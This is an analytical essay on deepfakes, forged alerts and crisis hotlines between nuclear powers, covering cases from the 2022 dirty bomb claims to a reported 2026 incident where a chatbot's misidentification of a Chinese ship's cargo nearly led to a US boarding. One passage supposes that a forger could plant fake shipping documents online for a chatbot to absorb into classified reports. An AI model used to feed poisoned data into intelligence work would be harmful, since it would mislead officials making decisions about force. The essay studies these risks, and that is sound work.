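In the dirty bomb dispute of autumn 2022, the callers were who they claimed to be. Ukraine's advance had left about 25,000 Russian troops at risk of being cut off on the west bank of the Dnipro. On October 23, Russian state media reported that Ukraine was preparing to explode a dirty bomb on its own soil and blame Russia. Meduza's *Shoigu calls his counterparts in the west to accuse Ukraine* (2022) reports that Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu began telephoning Western defence ministers with the same story shortly afterwards. Axios' *"Dirty bomb" fears prompt urgent U.S.-Russia calls* (2022) notes that his conversation with the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, was their second in three days, after months of little contact.

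The United States, Britain and France called the claim "transparently false" in a joint statement the same day. The heads of the Russian and American armed forces then spoke for the first time since May. On October 26 Shoigu repeated the claim to his Indian and Chinese counterparts, and Vladimir Putin oversaw an annual exercise that simulated a massive nuclear strike. India's defence minister told Shoigu that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons. The next day Putin said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and after October 28 the warnings stopped abruptly.

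Polina Sinovets gives the most alarming account of the episode. As Drollette summarises it, Sinovets argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, aiming to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while Russian troops escaped. The fakery that fact-checkers documented was cruder. Russia's foreign ministry published photographs as proof, which DW's *Russia's false case for a dirty bomb in Ukraine* (2022) traced to unrelated places, including reactors in Russia and a radioactive waste agency in Slovenia.

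Others read Russia's aims differently. The Institute for the Study of War (2022) thought Shoigu probably wanted to slow Western military aid. Lachlan MacKenzie, in CSIS's *Six Days in October*, finds good support for two of five explanations: that Russia was preparing to use a nuclear weapon, and that its leaders believed the story. The idea that Russia was making a deliberate nuclear threat has weaker support, since Russia made no clear demands and US officials observed no unusual movement of its nuclear forces.

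The calls carried the falsehood straight to the defence ministers of five nuclear powers. They may also have calmed matters, because Western governments could reject the story directly and warn Russia against acting on it. US officials later said that pressure from India and China had helped to deter Putin. But Russia was also withdrawing its troops, which is another possible reason the warnings ended, and Washington was still unsure after the calls what Moscow intended. Joe Biden said on October 25 that he did not know whether Russia was planning an attack of its own to blame on Ukraine.

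Authentication was irrelevant here, because it cannot show that a genuine sender is honest or well informed. Inspectors came closer to settling the facts. The International Atomic Energy Agency visited three Ukrainian sites and reported on November 3 that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. A missile alarm, unlike a dirty bomb allegation, leaves no time for such a visit. Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026) reports that a Russian intelligence service made a related claim in February 2026, accusing France and Britain of considering a transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine, and that both governments quickly denied it.

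### Unanswered calls

Dumbacher's claim that the United States and China have no hotline is wrong if taken literally. The two governments agreed on a line between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. But China does not always answer. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. On February 4, 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to China's defence minister. Beijing refused, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

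Military contacts resumed after Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023. Two years later Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels, which suggests that the existing ones had not been enough. Washington therefore cannot count on a quick answer, so Dumbacher is close to right in practice. The silence over the balloon did little harm, since nobody had to decide anything in minutes. A similar silence would be harder to interpret while a forged order from Xi was circulating.

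Washington and Moscow are better able to reach each other, though they have lost some routine contact. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had required regular data exchanges and notices about missiles and bombers, but Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The hotline and a 1988 agreement to announce ballistic missile launches are separate from the treaty, so they did not lapse with it. On the day New START expired, the US military's European Command announced that the two countries would restore high-level military dialogue.

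In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the US and Russian presidents existed but was not in use. Donald Trump and Putin have spoken by telephone several times since then. The loss of treaty notices may matter more for deepfakes, because analysts who receive routine reports of where missiles and bombers are can check a forged report against them.

### When the lines themselves fail

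In *Securing the Signal*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Steins (2025) sorts the ways a crisis line can fail into four scenarios and proposes remedies.

| Failure | Example | Proposed remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides lack shared rules for using the line | US–Russian military line in Syria | Voluntary rules on prompt replies, threats and authentication | Distrust slows agreement |
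| One side uses the line for threats or withholds replies | China's conditions for improving communication | The same rules, plus regular practice and notices of events such as missile tests | Notices may expose military activity |
| An impostor uses AI to pose as a leader | Video calls from a fake mayor of Kyiv | Fingerprint, iris or other biometric checks on the sender | Privacy fears and incompatible systems |
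| A cyberattack or electromagnetic pulse disables the line | Sabotage early in a conflict | A hardened network with satellite and ground links | Cost, and rivals may see it as escalatory |

In the Syrian case, the line worked but did not prevent deaths. Steins writes that Russian officers had begun using it to make vague threats. They warned US forces to leave a position, the Americans replied that they were staying, and the Russian side misread the reply and attacked, losing dozens of people. Jim Mattis, then the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the Russian command had assured the Americans that the attackers were not its people. If it did, an authentic channel again carried a false statement.

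Some of the proposed biometric checks would help more than others against deepfakes. Steins rates voiceprints as the type most open to misuse, and cloning software imitates the vocal features they measure. Preset codes for messages such as "No launch detected" look more useful because they would reduce ambiguity when there is no time for a long exchange, though a coded message could still be false.

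In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology tested a combination of these failures in Geneva. Diplomats, policy experts and technologists played the leaders of four fictional nuclear states. The scenario began with damage to undersea cables that cut internet and secure military communications, and more equipment failed with each turn. According to the institute, the players increasingly struggled to tell deliberate deception from accidental failure, a distinction that affected whether they should respond with diplomacy or force. The crisis also moved faster than they could verify what they heard. Intermediaries could authenticate messages, but only slowly.

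The loss of secure lines also pushed the players to try to reach each other through social media and public addresses, which fed distrust. This finding should worry sceptics most, because their argument depends on leaders having something better than public channels, where a deepfake is easiest to plant. The findings are preliminary, however, and the organisers built the scenario around failing equipment, so the exercise does not show how often such failures would happen.

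The institute's proposed solution is CATALINK, a system that would link the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Each leader would have a simple messaging device connected to a permanently active network that could keep working when satellites or cables fail. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official who spoke at the workshop, warned that even the most resilient military line fails if the person at the other end hesitates to respond, so governments need to decide before a crisis who is allowed to answer.

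## What fakes and false reports have done in real crises

Sceptics can also argue that governments seldom act on foreign lies, whether or not they have a hotline to check them. Lanoszka (2019) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Disinformation in International Politics*, but argues only that foreign disinformation does not change a state's alliances or its military build-up.

Three obstacles make it hard for a state to deceive a rival. No authority above states punishes liars, so governments distrust what rivals tell them. Leaders and voters also interpret news through experience, ideology and party loyalty, and a lie has to overcome these. The target can also correct the lie quickly or avoid repeating it. A forger can try to disguise the message, but a crude message reveals its origin, and a subtle one tends to repeat what people in the target country already say.

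Lanoszka tested the theory on Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania between 2014 and 2017. Many analysts expected Russian disinformation to work in these countries, which border Russia and have small armed forces and Russian-speaking minorities. In early 2017, as NATO battlegroups arrived, Russian-language media described the Baltic states as paranoid and NATO as unwelcome, aggressive and unable to protect them. Most of these stories got few shares. In December 2015, 81% of Lithuanians supported NATO membership, and support rose slightly over the next year. Latvia and Lithuania increased their defence spending, while Estonia largely kept to NATO's target of 2% of GDP.

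These figures cannot isolate the effect of disinformation. Russia had just annexed Crimea, which gave Baltic voters a strong reason to want NATO troops, and nobody knows how much stronger their support would have been without the campaign. Only 24% of Russian speakers in Estonia had confidence in NATO, against 78% of Estonian speakers. That gap could come from old loyalties, Russian media or both. Lanoszka acknowledges that an experiment exposing one group to disinformation over time would be a better test, but very expensive.

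The theory applies only partly to a decision made in minutes. Decisions about alliances and budgets take years and involve many people, whereas a president can order a launch alone. A correction the next morning, which is soon enough in an election, would come too late in a missile alarm.

Distrust of a rival also helps a government doubt a forged peace offer, but it makes a forged threat easier to believe. Lanoszka's point that confused leaders can turn to their intelligence services is stronger, as long as those services have not come to believe the falsehood too.

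### Forged speeches and false alarms

The table lists four prominent cases since 2022 in which someone imitated a leader or faked an attack. The first three fakes were apparently made with AI, but nobody has shown that the hackers behind the fourth used it.

| Case | What was faked | Who is known to have believed it | How fast it was exposed | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, March 2022 | Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms | No known military unit | The same day | Zelensky replied with a video of his own |
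| Washington, May 2023 | Image of an explosion near the Pentagon | Some news outlets and, briefly, share traders | Within about an hour | The local fire department denied it |
| Russian border regions, June 2023 | Vladimir Putin announcing an invasion and mobilisation | An unknown number of listeners | The same day | The Kremlin called it a hack |
| Ukraine and Russia, November 2026 | App warnings of radiation and nuclear attack | An unknown number of users | By the next morning | Both governments announced that the apps had been hacked |

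Ukraine's government warned that Russia might release a fake video of Zelensky surrendering. Two weeks later, hackers put one on a television channel's website, and people already had an explanation for it. The fake was also poorly made, with a head that did not fit the body. A better one might still have failed, because Zelensky had spent three weeks filming himself in Kyiv and refusing to leave, and soldiers who doubted the video could ask their commanders. Lanoszka's theory predicts that people will reject this kind of lie.

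The false Putin speech fitted its audience's fears better. Hacked radio and television stations near the border broadcast its claim that Ukrainian troops had invaded. That part was plausible because armed groups had crossed from Ukraine into Russia's Belgorod region in the previous two weeks. Nothing public suggests that Russian commanders acted on the speech, and an officer who hears on the radio that the country is mobilising will soon notice that no order has arrived.

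US share prices dipped for a few minutes in reaction to the Pentagon image. Acting on an unverified picture made some sense for traders, who could sell and buy back later at little cost. A president considering a nuclear strike has an incentive to verify first, because a strike cannot be undone.

The alert apps are closer to the feared scenario, because the false message was itself a warning of nuclear attack and reached people during a war. Morgade (2026), in the BBC's *Fake nuclear warnings issued after Ukrainian and Russian air alert apps hacked*, reports that Ukraine's Air Alert app sent red-level air raid warnings across the country late on November 1, 2026. Some users in Kyiv and elsewhere also received warnings of radiation, chemical attack and street fighting. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*, describes getting several of these warnings on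 a phone in Kyiv. They looked genuine and used the app's familiar voice. One, in Russian, warned of a possible strike with the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads.

A few hours later, users of the Russian emergency ministry's app read that "nuclear warheads" had been launched "across all regions" of the country, as Meduza's *Emergency alert apps hacked in Russia and Ukraine* (2026) reports. The ministry confirmed the hack and said the public alert system was unaffected. Ukraine's air force told people, "There is no radiation threat! Stay calm," according to i24NEWS's *Emergency alert apps in Ukraine and Russia hit by false nuclear warnings* (2026).

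Nothing published suggests that either military mistook the messages for an attack. That supports the sceptics, but it is a limited test because a false message in an alert app reaches residents without going through the crews who watch the radars.

The hack still did some harm. Antoniuk reports that the Ukrainian developers switched off notifications and suspended the service for a time, which also cut users off from its real warnings. Officials said other warning channels kept working, according to Open Magazine's *Ukraine Alert App Hacked, Sends False Nuclear Warnings*.

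Antoniuk describes the Russian hack as retaliation for the Ukrainian one, but CNN's Lister, Vlasova and Chernova (2026) write in *Fake warnings of nuclear attack* that any link is unclear. If Antoniuk is right, a false nuclear warning provoked a response within hours, but the response was another false warning, sent by hackers.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days in May 2025 while large numbers of fakes circulated. Their armies had a working hotline. The fighting followed an attack on April 22, when gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India struck what it called militant sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir.

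The best-known deepfake of the conflict showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. It drew hundreds of thousands of views on X, and several Indian news outlets ran it before fact-checkers exposed it. Indian television channels also spread falsehoods that required no AI, announcing that the navy had attacked the port of Karachi and that Pakistan had arrested its own army chief.

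Social media users claimed that Indian missiles had hit a suspected nuclear weapons storage site at Kirana Hills, and a forged official bulletin reported a radiation leak. India's air force denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no leak. Both statements came after the ceasefire, so they would have been little help to a government that needed an answer during the fighting.

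Real attacks drove the escalation. On May 10 India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and Pakistan struck back. Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. These contradictory statements from real officials were probably harder for India to interpret than anything a forger had posted.

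The same afternoon, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart on the hotline, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. American and other diplomats had been pressing both governments, and India disputes how much the American effort contributed. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held.

Sceptics have good reason to cite this case. The fakes reached millions of people, but the two officers could still speak to each other and settle the terms. Neither had to judge a video to know who was calling. The hoax caller of 2008, by contrast, had got through on an ordinary telephone.

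But the hotline had been available from the first day and did not prevent four days of escalation. The fakes may also have made it politically harder to stop fighting. Viewers who believed that their navy had destroyed Karachi could easily see a ceasefire as surrender. After the announcement, Indian social media users abused their foreign secretary so heavily that he locked his account on X. Nobody has shown how much of that anger came from false reports, and there is no public evidence that a fake changed a military decision on either side.

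### The report on the Chinese ship

AI-made videos also spread widely during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. BBC Verify found that the three most-watched fakes had more than 100 million views combined. Commanders had their own reports of what their missiles had hit, and no known military decision was based on the videos.

In the 2026 war with Iran, the AI-made falsehood that most clearly affected US forces was the US military's own mistaken report of nuclear components on a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Schuler (2026) sets out the sequence in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information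 with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and then misidentified the cargo.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The format apparently made it look like any other intelligence report. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials checked the underlying intelligence more closely and stopped the operation.

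The account rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch answered CNN's questions. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with discovering the error, while Schuler credits officials. The difference matters because a lucky find by one analyst would be less reassuring than a routine review.

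The episode offers the sceptics some support. Officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake, much as officers in 1979 compared NORAD's display with the sensor data. They had time because a cargo ship is slow. The operation they stopped was a boarding, and China would have had to respond with force, and several further decisions would have had to go badly, before anyone considered nuclear weapons. The source's remark about almost starting a war is a judgement about what might have followed.

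However, I think critics can draw more from this case, because the false report avoided all three of Lanoszka's obstacles. It came from a colleague, so distrust of a rival offered no protection. It also arrived when officers fighting Iran were presumably alert to any sign of nuclear supplies. Governments aim their countermeasures at foreign propaganda, but this was an American document in the proper format. Lanoszka's theory excludes accidental falsehoods, so it does not strictly cover this case, but that exclusion leaves out one of the more worrying ways AI can mislead a government.

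The episode also weakens the idea that secret channels protect commanders from bad public information. The chatbot mixed public and classified material, and readers of the finished report could not easily have told which the conclusion came from. A forger who knew that analysts worked this way could get false information into a classified report by planting a fake shipping document online for a chatbot to pick up, though nobody is known to have done this.

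Biddle stresses that the model made its mistake under direct human supervision. The commitment to keep a human in control of nuclear launches would not have helped, because humans were in control here too and believed what they read. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the general danger as false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' picture of events. It argues that governments should examine conventional forces and intelligence systems as well as nuclear command.

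One caught error is little evidence of how reliable the checks are. Suppose officials catch 95% of the false reports that get as far as a planned operation. After 14 such reports, there would be a 51% chance that at least one had got through (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Neither the real catch rate nor the number of false reports is known. Schuler notes that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. In its AI strategy, published in January 2026, the Pentagon aims to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff at every level of classification.

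Exercises could help measure the problem. NATO planners reportedly acted on a fake video during one exercise, but the report comes from a company that sells detection tools, and it is weak evidence without the exercise's design or results.

### Leaders who repost fakes and leaders who dismiss the truth

Political leaders see a good deal of material that no analyst has checked. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, issued a nuclear warning on Twitter in response to an invented news story, in which an Israeli minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Asif wrote that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied, also on Twitter, that the story was fictitious. The story was only text on an obscure website, and it fits the pattern of a hostile fake confirming what its target already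 believed. No forces are known to have moved, and Asif could not have ordered a launch alone.

Fakes that flatter a country can also fool its officials. Days after the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called Pakistan's air force the undisputed king of the skies. The claim came from a fake front page, as the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* pointed out.

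A person can repost a fake without believing it. In September 2025 Donald Trump's account posted, and later removed, an AI-made news segment in which an imitation of Trump promised Americans access to miracle "medbeds". Trump must have known he had never given the speech, so posts like this are weak evidence that a president would accept a fake as proof of an attack. They may do more damage abroad, because foreign officials have to work out which posts reflect policy.

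As fakes become common, people also find it easier to reject genuine recordings. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit to dishonest people the "liar's dividend". On September 2, 2025, Trump released footage of a US strike on a boat that he said had come from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister suggested that the video was AI-generated, although Reuters' initial checks found no sign of manipulation. The suggestion cast doubt on a real attack, but it may have been meant for the public, so it doesn't show what Venezuela's military believed.

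In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of public view after a stroke when his office released a New Year video at the end of 2018. He looked stiff and unnatural, and some opponents called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing the video as evidence that he was unfit to rule. Forensic examinations later found no sign of manipulation. The soldiers may well have acted anyway, because Bongo's illness was real, but the case shows that a genuine message meant to reassure people can have the opposite effect.

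In a nuclear crisis, a genuine reassurance would face the same suspicion as a forged one. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan, and took two days to admit it publicly. The missile carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate. If the same accident happened today and India's prime minister explained it on television within minutes, Pakistani officials might wonder whether the broadcast was a deepfake.
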